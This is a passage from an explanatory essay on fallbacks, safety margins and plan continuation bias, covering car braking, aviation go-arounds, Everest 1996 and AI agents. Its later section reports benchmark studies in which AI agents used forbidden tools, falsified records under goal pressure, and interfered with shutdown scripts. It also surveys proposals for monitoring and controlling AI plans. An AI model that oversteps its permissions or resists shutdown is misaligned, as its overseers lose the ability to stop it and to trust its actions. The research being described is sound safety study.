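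Few fallbacks get 3,000 trials. A company that needs to restore its database four times a year would take 750 years to reach that number. SpaceX's two successful Crew Dragon escape tests, taken alone, rule out only failure rates above about 78%. Confidence in that system comes mostly from analysis, and the tests are valuable because they check the analysis under difficult conditions.

The trials must also resemble the situations in which the system will need the fallback. Pek and Althoff's 127 driving experiments without a failure would put an upper bound of about 2.4% on the failure rate if they were a random sample of dangerous situations, but the researchers chose the situations. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each make one emergency stop a month makes 3,000 stops in three months. But stops in summer provide little evidence about stopping on ice, and a software update that changes the stopping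 maneuver may make earlier trials irrelevant.

### When the need and the failure have the same cause

The chance of an accident is

P(needed) × P(fails, given needed).

A fallback can fail far more often when it is needed than in routine tests, because whatever made it necessary may also make it less likely to work.

Suppose a car needs an emergency stop once in 10,000 hours, and the stop fails in 1 of 1,000 tests on dry roads. Multiplying these rates gives one accident in 10 million hours. But if a fifth of real emergencies happen on ice, where one stop in four fails, the overall failure rate is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.25, or about 5%. This is about 51 times the rate in the tests and means an accident about once in 200,000 hours.

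Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single event disables several things meant to back each other up. At Fukushima, the earthquake cut off outside power, which made the backup generators necessary, and also caused the tsunami that flooded them. On Grigorev's course website, one command deleted the database and its automatic backups.

Extra copies give little protection against a shared cause, as the calculation for two engines showed. Suppose each of two backups fails in 1 of 100 uses, and a tenth of these failures have a cause that disables every copy. Both then fail together about once in 900 uses, compared with once in 10,000 if their failures were independent. With a third copy, all three still fail together about once in 1,000 uses.

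Testing each copy separately would not reveal the problem. A reviewer can look for it by listing the events that would make the fallback necessary, then checking how each event would affect the fallback's power, sensors, software and staff.

### Choosing a remedy

A second, independent sensor helps when the system may misjudge its own state. The second sensor should work on a different principle from the first, since fog can blind two cameras at once but affects radar much less. If either sensor can trigger the fallback, the system will miss fewer emergencies but have more false alarms.

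A simpler fallback has fewer parts that can fail and fewer assumptions that can be wrong. A car that can stop using only its wheel-speed and steering sensors still has a fallback after it loses its cameras and GPS. But a simple fallback may work from fewer states or end in a worse place. The hopping robot's simple backup controller had a small verified safe region, so the shield always blocked the learned policy. A straight-line stop is easy to check, but it may leave the car in a motorway lane.

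Rehearsals rarely provide enough trials to prove a low failure rate, but they are good at finding serious faults. If a fallback fails one time in five, 14 realistic trials have a 96% chance of revealing at least one failure. A realistic trial has to recreate the conditions of the emergency, for example by restoring a database without the account that normally controls it. Some fallbacks are too dangerous to rehearse in full. NASA never flew the Shuttle's return-to-launch-site abort, so crews could practise it only in simulators.

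Triggering the fallback early protects against errors in the dynamics model. If the car starts to brake 50 m from the wall instead of 40 m, it spends half a second less at full speed and can stop even with the weaker brakes. It may also have time to try another maneuver if the first fails. Auto GCAS deliberately triggers late, so it has little room for error in its model of the aircraft or the terrain.

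When braking performance is uncertain, triggering the fallback early is the first thing to try, because an engineer can calculate the margin. If the fallback is wrong for the situation, an early trigger only makes the same mistake sooner, so independent sensing is more useful. An engineer can't calculate a margin for a hazard nobody has thought of, but a realistic rehearsal may reveal it before the system has to rely on the fallback.

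## What it costs to keep a fallback available

A system must keep a fallback available on every segment, although the fallback helps only on the few that go wrong. A system that must always be able to stop, turn back or undo its work cannot enter some states or reach some goals, and it may move more slowly towards the rest. Its safety filter may interrupt plans that would have ended well. It may also have to carry extra equipment or fuel, and use computing time for checks and saved copies. Using the fallback can also create a hazard, as when a car brakes hard in front of a truck.

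### The gap between two cars

Two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, one behind the other. The rear car reacts after 1 second and brakes at 5 m/s², so it travels 20 m before braking and 40 m while braking. If its planner allows for the car ahead stopping instantly, it needs a gap of 60 m. But if the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s², that car travels at least 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m before it stops, and a gap of 35 m is enough.

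If each car is 5 m long, a lane with 60 m gaps carries 20/65 cars per second, or about 1,100 an hour. With 35 m gaps, it carries 20/40 per second, or 1,800 an hour. The fallback is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the worst case the planner assumes. Other changes to the 35 m case have effects just as large.

| Change | Gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 m | 1,800 |
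| The car ahead may stop instantly | 60 m | 1,110 |
| The car ahead brakes at no more than 5 m/s² | 20 m | 2,880 |
| The following car reacts in 0.5 s | 25 m | 2,400 |
| The following car brakes at only 3 m/s² | 62 m | 1,080 |
| The following car may accelerate at 2 m/s² until it reacts | 44 m | 1,460 |

The last row resembles the worst case in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe distances. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that comparing stopping points can give too small a gap if the following car can brake harder than the car ahead. If the following car brakes at 8 m/s² and the car ahead at 5 m/s², comparing stopping points gives a gap of 5 m. But the cars are closest while both are still moving, so the following car needs 6.7 m.

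If planners allow for the car ahead stopping instantly, a lane carries the most traffic, about 1,490 cars an hour, when everyone drives at 7 m/s. Driving slower than that reduces the flow. Le Vine, Kong and colleagues (2017), in *Vehicle automation and freeway ‘pipeline’ capacity*, studied automated cars that obey a US legal rule requiring drivers to be able to stop within the clear distance ahead. Under their baseline assumptions, a road with such cars could carry more traffic at full speed than one with human drivers, but speeds would fall more steeply as the road filled up.

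Human drivers are a misleading standard because they often break that rule. Le Vine and colleagues cite research showing that strict compliance would limit drivers to about 20 mph on unlit roads at night. Part of the apparent loss in performance from keeping a fallback therefore comes from taking a precaution that people already skip.

### Lost options and needless interventions

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, measured the drawbacks of a fallback layer on an early machine-learned driving planner. The layer checked each planned trajectory for likely collisions, traffic violations and physically impossible movements, and replaced any trajectory that failed with the most similar one that passed.

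In simulation, the layer reduced collisions from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles. It also increased "passiveness" by 29.5%, from 213.9 to 277.0 events per 1,000 miles. In these events, the car fell behind the recorded human driver and was more than 5 m/s slower. Uncomfortable braking fell from 312.8 events to 24.2. During more than 150 miles of road tests in San Francisco, the layer controlled the car for about 7.9% of the driving time.

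The layer added 63 delays and prevented 87 collisions, which was worthwhile only because the planner was so poor. If a much better planner would crash once in a million miles without the layer, and the layer still caused delays at the same rate, there would be about 63,000 delays for each prevented collision. A better planner should also trigger the layer less often, but the number of delays per prevented collision can still rise as planners improve.

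Similarly, Park and colleagues' filter eliminated the collisions that had occurred in 15% of cases in simulated intersections with five vehicles, but it intervened in 38% of cases.

A needless intervention can be dangerous if it is abrupt. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018), in *Vision Zero*, explain that automatic emergency braking starts late and brakes hard, so a false alarm may cause a rear-end crash. Manufacturers therefore tune it to give very few false alarms, which makes it miss more real dangers. The three, who worked for the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed braking earlier and more gently so that a system could tolerate more false alarms. But gentle braking takes more room. In the table above, lowering the braking rate from 5 to 3 m/s² reduces road capacity about as much as allowing for an instant stop does.

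Keeping a fallback available can leave a predictive controller unable to find a plan from some starting states. The one-number system described earlier can move by at most 1 per step and must end each plan in the terminal set, within 2 of its target. With a two-step horizon, it can start at most 4 away. Starting 5 away would be safe, but the controller rejects it because reaching the terminal set would take three steps.

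### Weight, fuel and distance

The longer a rocket carries its launch escape system, the less payload it can take to orbit. Suppose a rocket weighs 530 tonnes at liftoff and 130 tonnes when its first stage burns out. It drops the empty first stage, which weighs 30 tonnes, and the second stage burns 70 tonnes of propellant to reach orbit. If the exhaust speed is 3 km/s for the first stage and 4.4 km/s for the second, the rocket equation shows that a 4-tonne escape tower dropped with the first stage reduces the payload by about 0.6 tonnes. Escape engines of the same weight that stay attached all the way to orbit, as Crew Dragon's do, would reduce it by the full 4 tonnes.

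Airlines pay to carry diversion fuel even on flights that don't divert. By a common rule of thumb, an airliner burns about 3% of the weight of any extra fuel each hour to carry it. Carrying five extra tonnes on a seven-hour flight therefore burns about one tonne.

Diversion limits can also lengthen a route. In the earlier example, two airports are 2,000 nautical miles apart. If a third airport lies 1,200 miles to one side of the midpoint, a 120-minute limit requires the aircraft to stay within 800 miles of at least one of the three. The shortest permitted route bends towards the third airport and is about 2,330 miles long. At 480 knots, it takes 42 minutes longer than the direct route, which a 180-minute limit allows.

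### Saving an AI agent's work

Saving software state so that it can be restored adds little time if each save copies only what has changed. In *Planarian*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) saved an agent's files and running programs after every tool call. Copying only the changes added 1% to the time for nine system administration tasks and less than 3% for 16 software configuration tasks. Saving a full copy each time added 20% and 59%, respectively.

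Much of the saving happens while the agent waits for its language model to respond, so saving causes little delay. In 50 database tasks, Guo and colleagues also recorded how to reverse each change to an external database, and the total overhead was 3%. That method assumes nobody else is changing the same data.

The overhead matters more when an agent explores many alternatives and often backtracks. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *DeltaBox* that saving and restoring state took 39–51% of total search time with existing methods. Their system reduced this to 1–2%. An average step changed about 12% of the memory in use and only 0.005% of the file data, so most of the copying in earlier methods was unnecessary.

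Saving fallback copies can be quick on average but still cause occasional long delays and require a lot of storage. *ToolSched* (2026) reports that saving a copy before each command took 54 milliseconds on average, but one copy took almost 30 seconds. Each copy occupied about 600 MB, so keeping all 1,946 would have required about 1.2 terabytes. The system needed only nine of them, to recover from overloaded computers, so this rate does not indicate how often agents make harmful mistakes.

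Holding back an agent's actions for approval adds more overhead than saving copies. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds an agent's file changes and outgoing messages until it has checked them together. In 45 workflows that each contained a risky action, the average time rose by 22.7%, from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, when the approver accepted everything. It fell by 7.5% when the approver rejected risky actions, because those runs ended early. The agent's success rate did not fall on two sets of ordinary tasks.

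A fast fallback doesn't help if it restores too little for the agent to resume its task. *Cordon* compares its own rollback with a basic restore in Git, the standard version-control tool for code. The Git restore took 11 milliseconds but typically left 73 differences in the files, and the agent could not resume its task in any of 15 trials. Cordon's rollback took 4 milliseconds, left no differences and let the agent resume every time.

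### When a fallback is worth its cost

Suppose a fallback costs c per segment, the segment has a probability p of needing it, and it would then prevent a loss of L on average. It is worth keeping if

c < p × L.

L should account for the chance that the fallback fails, and c should include the harm from using the fallback needlessly and the value of the plans that keeping it available rules out.

Saving an agent's state might cost 10 cents per segment. If 1 segment in 200 needs a rollback and repairing the damage by hand would cost $400, saving the state avoids an expected $2 in repairs per segment, so it is worth doing. A $30 review of each segment would not be worth doing if it prevented only the same damage.

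It is harder to judge whether a backup is worth its cost when it guards against a rare catastrophe, because the probability of the catastrophe is so uncertain. Suppose a company's agent could destroy data worth $10 million, and an independent backup would cost $30 per segment. The company is 90% confident that the chance of this loss is 1 in 10 million per segment, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000. If the company uses only the likelier value, the expected loss is $1 per segment and the backup looks wasteful. Averaging over both values gives a chance of about 1 in 100,000 and an expected loss of about $100, nearly all of it from the less likely value, so the company should keep the backup.

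A $30 backup stops being worthwhile when the chance of a loss per segment falls below 3 in a million. By the rule of 3/n from the previous section, the company would need a million segments without a loss to show with 95% confidence that the chance is that low.

The rule also treats a certain loss of $100 as equivalent to a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $10 million. A company that would not survive the larger loss should not treat the two as equivalent. It can instead limit its total risk over a year, since a 1-in-100,000 chance per segment adds up to almost 10% over 10,000 segments.

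In *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, Yan (2025) tested a prototype that copied a whole project before each risky command. Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%, but the paper's own times of 4.69 and 6.51 seconds imply 39%. Yan justifies the delay by arguing that the cost of recovering from a ruined production database is "essentially infinite". An infinite loss would justify any precaution, including never running the agent, so an approver needs a finite estimate. The estimate must also include disasters that the fallback could cause, such as when a Soyuz escape tower fired while workers were near the pad.

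### Lowering the cost

Preparing a fallback only where it is likely to be worth having reduces overhead. *TideSand* (2026) describes a system that saves an agent's state only before calls that could overload the computer, and only if saving is quick compared with the call. It saved state before fewer than 3% of calls and added less than 2% to processor use. However, if a call causes trouble unexpectedly, there is no saved state to return to.

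A second fallback can make more states acceptable. *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (2020) proves that cars that can swerve as well as brake can safely follow more closely at high speed than cars that can only brake. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, but the time needed to move sideways stays about the same. If a car reacts in 1 second and then needs 1.5 seconds to clear its lane, it can avoid a stationary obstacle 75 m ahead at 30 m/s, whereas stopping at 5 m/s² would take 120 m. At 10 m/s, stopping takes only 20 m and swerving takes 25 m. Swerving is least useful on full motorways, where road capacity matters most, because, as Le Vine and colleagues note, a car there cannot count on space in the next lane.

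Searching for fallbacks along more varied routes also reduces needless interventions. Park and colleagues tested two ways of sampling possible escapes for a robot among obstacles. The method that spread its samples over several routes intervened in 19% fewer states than the one that concentrated on a single route. Using 20 times as many samples reduced interventions by less than 4% with either method.

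A filter can also delay the switch to its fallback. Gatekeeper does this, so it interrupted the planner less than the other filters in the comparison by Kim and colleagues. In predictive control, a longer horizon or a larger terminal set lets the controller start from more states. Brunner, Lazar and Allgöwer (2013), in *Stabilizing Linear Model Predictive Control*, built a larger terminal set around one stored trajectory. From the start of that trajectory, a one-step horizon with the larger set produced almost the same motion as a ten-step horizon with the original set, but from another starting state the controller still needed a seven-step horizon.

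The branching planners described earlier can avoid some unnecessary braking because their first steps suit both the nominal plan and the fallback. In *Decision-theoretic MPC*, Taş, Brusius and Stiller (2023) simulated a car whose sensors reported a slow vehicle 15 m ahead, with a 50% chance that it was real. A conventional planner treated the vehicle as real and braked. Their branching planner only required full braking to remain possible throughout these shared first steps, so the car slowed more gently while it waited for better information.

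The stretch shared by the main plan and its fallback has to be short. Taş and colleagues warn that slow replanning and a limited view can keep a car below its desired speed, because it must still be able to stop after completing the steps it has committed to. A car with 50 m of clear view that brakes at 5 m/s² can drive at about 20 m/s if it commits to 0.4 seconds at a time, but must stay below 14.5 m/s if it commits to 2 seconds.

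## Pressing on past the turnaround point under goal pressure

A fallback protects people only if the person in charge uses it. One reason people fail to do so is what psychologists who study pilots call plan continuation bias, the tendency to keep to a plan after conditions have changed enough to require a new one. Pilots call it "press-on-itis".

The best-measured example is the unstable approach, in which an airliner comes in to land too fast, too high, or without its flaps and wheels in position. The fallback is a go-around, in which the crew add power, climb away and try again, and they can do this until they deploy the thrust reversers on the runway. Most airlines require a go-around if the approach is unstable below a set height, but crews rarely do one.

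### Why people continue

Conditions often get worse gradually, so no single moment clearly calls for a new plan. A diversion also costs money, and Orasanu and Martin point out in *Errors in Aviation Decision Making* (1998) that a crew will find one harder to justify when the evidence is ambiguous. Crews who have landed in similar weather before expect to succeed again. People tend to take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, so a crew that sees a diversion as a loss may gamble on landing.

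People also seem more likely to press on when they are near the goal. Orasanu, Fischer and Davison (2002), in *Risk Perception*, cite an MIT study in which pilots were more likely to fly through thunderstorms, instead of around them, the closer they were to the airport. This may be partly sensible for pilots, because the flight becomes safe at the destination, whereas a mountain's summit is the point furthest from safety.

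The evidence for sunk cost, the reluctance to abandon something after investing in it, is weaker. Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare tested it in a 2002 simulator experiment with pilots flying by sight. Pilots who met bad weather early in the flight flew further into it before diverting than pilots who met it late, which is the opposite of what we would expect if sunk cost were the main cause. The early group was also more optimistic about the conditions, so misjudging the weather explains the result better than reluctance to waste the trip.

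Pilots face commercial pressure even on uneventful flights. Orasanu and colleagues asked pilots at a large US airline what came to mind when they thought about risk, and 79% of the answers concerned physical safety. But the pilots said that risks to schedules, costs and their own careers affected their decisions more often than physical risks did. A go-around can also feel like an admission of failure, especially in front of a colleague.

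### What the accident studies found

The US National Transportation Safety Board examined 37 airline accidents in which the crew's behaviour was a cause. Poor tactical decisions contributed to 25 of them, and Orasanu and colleagues classify about three-quarters of these decisions as plan continuation errors. They also cite an analysis that found such errors in 62% of bad-weather accidents among private and charter flights.

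*The Limits of Expertise* (Dismukes, Berman and Loukopoulos, 2006) reviews the 19 US airline accidents between 1991 and 2000 that investigators blamed mainly on the crew. Berman and Dismukes, writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, report that plan continuation bias was apparent in at least nine of them.

Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 continued an unstable approach to Burbank, California, in March 2000. At 1,000 feet, where company rules required a stable approach, the aircraft was more than 50 knots too fast and descending at over three times the desired rate. The first officer could see that the approach broke the limits, but kept quiet because the captain was already trying to correct it. The aircraft touched down at 182 knots, over 40 knots too fast, and crashed through a fence at the end of the runway. Two passengers were seriously hurt. The captain later said he'd had no idea the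 speed was so high. Flying the approach had taken up the crew's attention, which left them less able to judge whether to continue it.

Accident files are a biased sample because they leave out crews who made the same choice and landed safely. Orasanu and Martin warn that hindsight makes a decision look like an error because it ended badly, even though the next aircraft might land safely in the same wind. Dismukes and colleagues tried to limit hindsight bias by asking whether any experienced crew, knowing only what the accident crew knew at the time, might have done the same. They thought almost all would have been vulnerable. These experts knew the outcome when they made that judgment, so their approach reduces the bias but does not remove it.

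### How seldom crews go around

Routine flight data avoid that problem because they include the landings that went well. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports that 3.5 to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews go around from only about 3% of those. *Improving Pilot Go-Around Decision Making and Outcomes* (2024), from the US aviation safety group CAST, puts the go-around rate for unstable approaches below 5%, rising to 18% for the most extreme cases.

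Landing from an unstable approach usually ends well. According to the British regulator's notice *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (UK CAA, 2026), landing from one makes a later adverse event, most often a hard landing or a tail strike, 80 to 100 times more likely. If such events followed 1 in 10,000 stable approaches, they would follow about 1 in 100 unstable ones, and a pilot could land from dozens of these without trouble. The ratio probably overstates the effect of the decision to land, since gusty wind can both destabilize an approach and cause a hard landing.

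Blajev and Curtis also surveyed 2,340 pilots. The survey randomly assigned those who had flown both a go-around and an unstable landing in the past five years to describe one or the other. Pilots describing a go-around rated the risk of the instability 4.2 on a six-point scale, while those describing a landing rated it 2.4. The two groups were equally confident that they could fly a go-around. Both said commercial pressure had little influence, rating it 1.4 and 1.6 out of 4.

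This suggests that crews land mainly because the approach doesn't seem dangerous to them. But the researchers randomized which event a pilot recalled, not the conditions of the flight, and pilots who went around may remember the danger as greater because that justifies their choice.

Some of these crews may have been right to land, because go-arounds carry their own risk. The pilots reported a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding an aircraft limit, in about one in ten go-arounds. Many also considered their company's criteria unrealistic. But overly strict criteria can't fully explain the decisions to land, because crews landed from 82% of even the most extreme approaches in the US data.

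Managers often don't know how common this is. In a separate survey of 128 airline managers, only 34 would estimate the industry's compliance rate, and their average estimate was 20%.

### Everest, May 1996

On 10 May 1996, two commercial teams led by Rob Hall and Scott Fischer were climbing the last part of Everest from the south. They had left their highest camp around midnight, and their bottled oxygen would run out in the late afternoon. To get down before then, climbers had to turn back by early afternoon, wherever they were.

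Survivors disagree about the turnaround time. Jon Krakauer, a journalist on Hall's team, wrote in *Into Thin Air* (1997) that Hall had mentioned both 1 p.m. and 2 p.m. and never chose between them. Lou Kasischke, another of Hall's clients, maintains in *After the Wind* (2014) that it was 1 p.m.

The climbers lost time in queues and at places where nobody had yet fixed ropes. At about 11:30 a.m., Kasischke and two teammates, Stuart Hutchison and John Taske, decided they would reach the summit too late and turned back. The first climbers reached the top soon after 1 p.m., but others were still arriving after 2. Fischer got there at about 3:40. Hall waited near the top for a client, Doug Hansen, who arrived after 4.

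A storm caught the teams on the way down. Hall, Hansen, Fischer, the guide Andy Harris and the client Yasuko Namba died. Three Indian climbers on the north side of the mountain died in the same storm.

Hansen had a particular reason to continue, because Hall had turned him back near the summit a year earlier and then encouraged him to try again. Hall understood the value of turning back. A week before the disaster, he had praised the climber Göran Kropp for stopping just short of the top.

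Scholars explain the missed turnaround differently. In *Lessons from Everest* (2002), Michael Roberto attributes it to individual biases, such as sunk cost and overconfidence, and to the clients' and junior guides' reluctance to challenge the leaders. He adds that the climb's steps were so interdependent that one delay caused the next. Christopher Kayes (2004) puts more weight on the teams' narrow goal and dependence on their leaders, which left them unable to adapt when the plan broke down. Michael Elmes and David Barry (1999) emphasize the commercialization of climbing and the psychology of leaders and paying clients. A firm turnaround time would address much of what Roberto describes, but if Elmes and Barry are right, a leader selling summits would still be tempted to ignore it.

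All three explanations rely heavily on accounts from survivors who had been exhausted and short of oxygen, and the two leaders died before they could give theirs. The survivors also disagree about who was at fault. Krakauer criticized Anatoli Boukreev, one of Fischer's guides, for climbing without bottled oxygen and descending ahead of the clients. In *The Climb* (1997), Boukreev replied that Fischer had approved the early descent so that a guide would be ready to help. Boukreev later went out into the storm and brought back three people. If the storm had come a day later, many of the late summits might now count as successes, and few people would have studied the decision to continue, even though it would have been just as risky.

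### Which countermeasures work

A limit chosen in advance helps because people set it before they are tired or close to the goal. Airline crews calculate V1, the takeoff decision speed, before departure for the same reason. The limit has to be definite, unlike Hall's, and people have to believe in it.

Air Canada tried to make its go-around limit more believable by lowering it from 500 to 200 feet, though crews still aim to be stable at 500 feet. The slide presentation *Stabilized Approach, Landing and Go-Around (SALGA)* reports that the rate of unstable approaches that continued to landing fell from 1.10 in 2019 to 0.36. The stated reduction is 74%, but those rates give 67%. Part of the fall may come from the new limit, because an approach that becomes stable between 500 and 200 feet no longer breaks the rule. However, the rate of aircraft flying well above the correct path between 1,000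 and 200 feet also fell, from 1.65 to 0.37, which suggests that flying improved too.

A no-fault policy promises pilots that nobody will punish them for going around. Porter Airlines, a Canadian carrier, introduced one and also required the monitoring pilot to call out "stable" or name the deviation at 500 and 100 feet. Go-arounds rose from 0.75 to 1.73 per 1,000 flights, according to Gronlund's *Reporting and Analyzing Data Equals Positive Safety Outcomes*. Because Porter made both changes together, we can't tell from these figures which of them mattered. If Porter's approaches were unstable as often as the industry average, going around from every unstable approach would have meant at least 35 go-arounds per 1,000 flights.

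A no-fault go-around policy alone may add little, because few pilots expected punishment for going around. In the survey by Blajev and Curtis, at most 7% of any group said their company reprimanded pilots for it. After a crew continued an unstable approach near Darwin in February 2025, their airline reissued its no-fault policy, according to ATSB's *E190 continued unstable approach into Darwin*.

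The British notice goes further. Captains may still land from an unstable approach, but they should be able to justify it by naming a specific hazard that makes going around more dangerous. Schedule pressure and unease about going around do not count. The regulator issued the notice only in August 2026, so its effect is not yet known. Near-total compliance seems possible, since a couple of airlines told Blajev and Curtis that their crews go around almost every time an approach is unstable.

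Another person can also prompt a go-around. In the survey, 56% of pilots who went around recalled someone urging it, compared with 13% of those who landed. That person needs to be free of the pressure the pilot is under. In June 1999, American Airlines Flight 1420 left Dallas over two hours late for Little Rock. According to a timeline from NASA (2009), the airline's dispatcher, who was on the ground but had the same schedule to keep, suggested hurrying to arrive between thunderstorms. The crew landed in the storm, and the crash killed 11 people.

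Blajev and Curtis think automatic warnings could be the most effective single measure, because such warnings don't depend on a pilot's judgment or willingness to speak up. But the crew of Flight 1455 continued the approach despite repeated automatic calls of "sink rate" and "pull up". A system that takes control of the aircraft, as Auto GCAS does, avoids this weakness but needs a maneuver that is safe to start without the pilot's agreement.

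### AI agents under goal pressure

Companies also give AI agents targets, and in 2025 several groups tested whether pressure to meet them leads agents to break rules.

PropensityBench, from Scale AI and academic colleagues, gave each model a task, a permitted tool that kept failing and a forbidden tool that would work. The researchers then added messages about deadlines, financial losses and similar pressures. On average, a dozen models used the forbidden tool in about 19% of cases without pressure and about 47% with it. Under pressure, OpenAI's o3 used it in 10.5% of cases and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79%. Because the tasks were the same with and without pressure, this is better evidence than the pilot survey that pressure causes the behavior.

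ODCV-Bench, released in December 2025, used 40 simulated workplace tasks in which breaking a legal, ethical or safety rule made a performance target easier to reach. An agent scheduling vaccine deliveries, for instance, could falsify drivers' rest records. Of the 12 models tested, nine broke the rules in 30 to 50% of runs. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 1.3%, and Gemini 3 Pro the highest, at 71.4%.

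Palisade Research tested a stop condition by giving AI agents a series of maths problems, then warning them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. In 79 of 100 runs, o3 interfered with the shutdown program and carried on. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it interfered in 7 of 100. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that the original instructions were ambiguous, and found that the resistance disappeared when they stated that shutdown took priority over the task. In later tests by Palisade, some models, including Grok 4, still interfered despite explicit instructions.

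Newer models have replaced those in all three studies, so the rates may not apply to current agents. Models from the same period differed widely, which suggests that training can greatly reduce the problem.

These results resemble plan continuation bias, but the causes may differ. None of the three studies varied how much of the task an agent had already completed, so they provide no evidence that sunk cost or nearness to the goal influenced the agents. In ODCV-Bench, models often judged their own actions unethical when researchers asked about them separately, whereas most pilots who landed from an unstable approach had not thought it very risky. Better information about the danger might change a pilot's decision, but it may not stop an agent that already recognizes the violation.

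## Requiring a fallback from AI plan segments

An agent that recognizes a violation and continues anyway is poorly suited to decide when to use its own fallback. Several proposals for safer AI therefore assign planning, checking and acting to different systems.

### Open agencies

Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* borrows the structure of organizations that build factories or develop drugs. Some AI models generate competing plans, others criticize them, and separate systems carry out the selected plan in small steps with fixed schedules and budgets. Independent monitors check the results so the plan can change. A later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, has people choose between plans and adds that plans should include "plans for revising plans".

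This structure gives an approver a written plan to inspect, and Drexler considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection. But a small step can still end in a state with no fallback. For example, an agent can meet its deadline and stay within budget while deleting a company's only copy of its records.

David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, proposed a more mathematical version in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a draft from December 2022. It separates learning a model of the world, planning with that model and acting in real time, and each policy runs for a limited time. Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems* likewise replaces the shutdown button with a shutdown timer, so that people can change course periodically. A timer limits how long a plan runs but does not make its last state safe. If the timer expired while an agent was switching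 a shop from one database to another, customers might be unable to order.

### Guaranteed safe AI and ARIA's programme

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee. A world model predicts the effects of the system's outputs, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The paper ranks verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to check. Standardized tests reach level 2, and a strong guarantee needs at least level 8.

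One of their examples is an automated car with a fallback. The car must meet a full set of rules in the situations it was designed for. Outside those situations, a backup system must maintain a smaller core of safety rules, using weaker assumptions about the surroundings. Monitors check during driving whether the main system's assumptions still hold, and trigger the backup if they do not.

The most exact statement of the rule for AI is in a footnote to *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), which set out a research programme for ARIA, a British government research funder. The footnote describes a "black-box simplex architecture", which applies the Simplex idea to a controller nobody can inspect. Before every action, a verifier must certify that a backup controller would very likely still be able to bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If certification fails or takes too long, the backup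 takes over, relying on the certificate from the previous step. This is close to model predictive shielding, and the same kind of induction proves it safe. *Safeguarded AI* also calls its overall workflow a "gatekeeper", which is different from the flight-planning method of that name.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the planned machine-learning phase because, according to its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general AI models were improving so fast that many of the abilities it wanted to fund would soon exist anyway. It also dropped a planned call for projects that control physical systems, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. It is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents.

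In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann still lists a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller as one possible application. But the programme no longer expects timely international agreement on the gatekeeper workflow. The programme is due to end in late 2027, so it may finish without testing the footnote's rule on a physical system.

Other researchers are building safety filters for AI agents. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) does this for generative AI. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) treats the language model as a controller and the software around it as the system it controls. Since nobody has equations for that software, the method learns its behaviour from logs. The researchers built one filter from a scripted agent's logs and tested it with that agent and three language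 models. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), most agent safety systems still concentrate on detecting or blocking unsafe behaviour, and few can repair it.

### A form that an approver can check

An approver can turn the rule into a form with seven entries for each segment:

- the end state, described so that a program can test for it
- the safe set that contains the end state
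- the fallback
- the person or program that will execute the fallback
- the evidence that it works
- the time or event after which it no longer works
- the condition that triggers it

Suppose an AI agent is moving a company's two million customer records from an old database to a new one. It divides the work into four segments.

| | 1. Copy the records | 2. Send changes to both databases | 3. Switch customers to the new database | 4. Delete the old database |
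|---|---|---|---|---|
| End state | The new database holds a full copy | Both databases are up to date, and customers use the old one | Customers use the new database, which sends changes back to the old one | Only the new database exists |
| Safe set | The old database is complete and takes orders | The old database is complete and takes orders | One database takes orders, and the other is at most a minute behind | The new database takes orders and has a separate backup less than an hour old |
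| Fallback | Delete the copy | Stop sending changes to the new database | Switch customers back | Restore the new database from its backup; nobody can return to the old one |
| Executor | Engineer on duty | Monitoring script | Monitoring script, using an account the agent cannot control | Backup team |
| Evidence | The agent has read-only access to the old database | Trial with 1% of changes | Rehearsal last night, which took four minutes | Full test restore this week, which took three hours |
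| Expiry | Start of segment 2 | Start of segment 3 | The old database falls over a minute behind, or its licence ends | 30 days after the test restore |
| Trigger | Record counts differ | The old database slows by 20% | Over 1% of orders fail for five minutes | The new database loses or corrupts data |

Filling in the form exposes weak fallbacks. In segment 3, for example, the company could switch customers back to the old database without having sent it the changes, but it would lose every order placed since the switch. At 500 orders an hour, that is 3,000 orders after six hours.

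Segment 4 has a fallback if the new database fails but none if the agent copies the data incorrectly. If the agent cut long customer notes to 255 characters, restoring the backup would bring back the shortened notes, and the full text would be lost. The form should therefore state which failures each fallback covers.

Software such as POLAR, from Kang and colleagues, can fill in the fallback entry, but somebody still has to test that the fallback works.

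### The case for the rule

Some errors appear only after the segment that caused them has ended. In the database example, suppose there is an 8% chance that the copying damaged some records without anyone noticing. Repairing them would cost $200,000 without the old database and almost nothing with it. If the company deletes the old database immediately after the switch, the expected loss is $16,000. Suppose each week of normal use halves the chance that an error remains hidden, and keeping the old database costs $600 a week. The company should wait four weeks, because the fourth week reduces the expected loss by $1,000 and the fifth by only $500. It should wait longer if the damage would show up only in a quarterly report.

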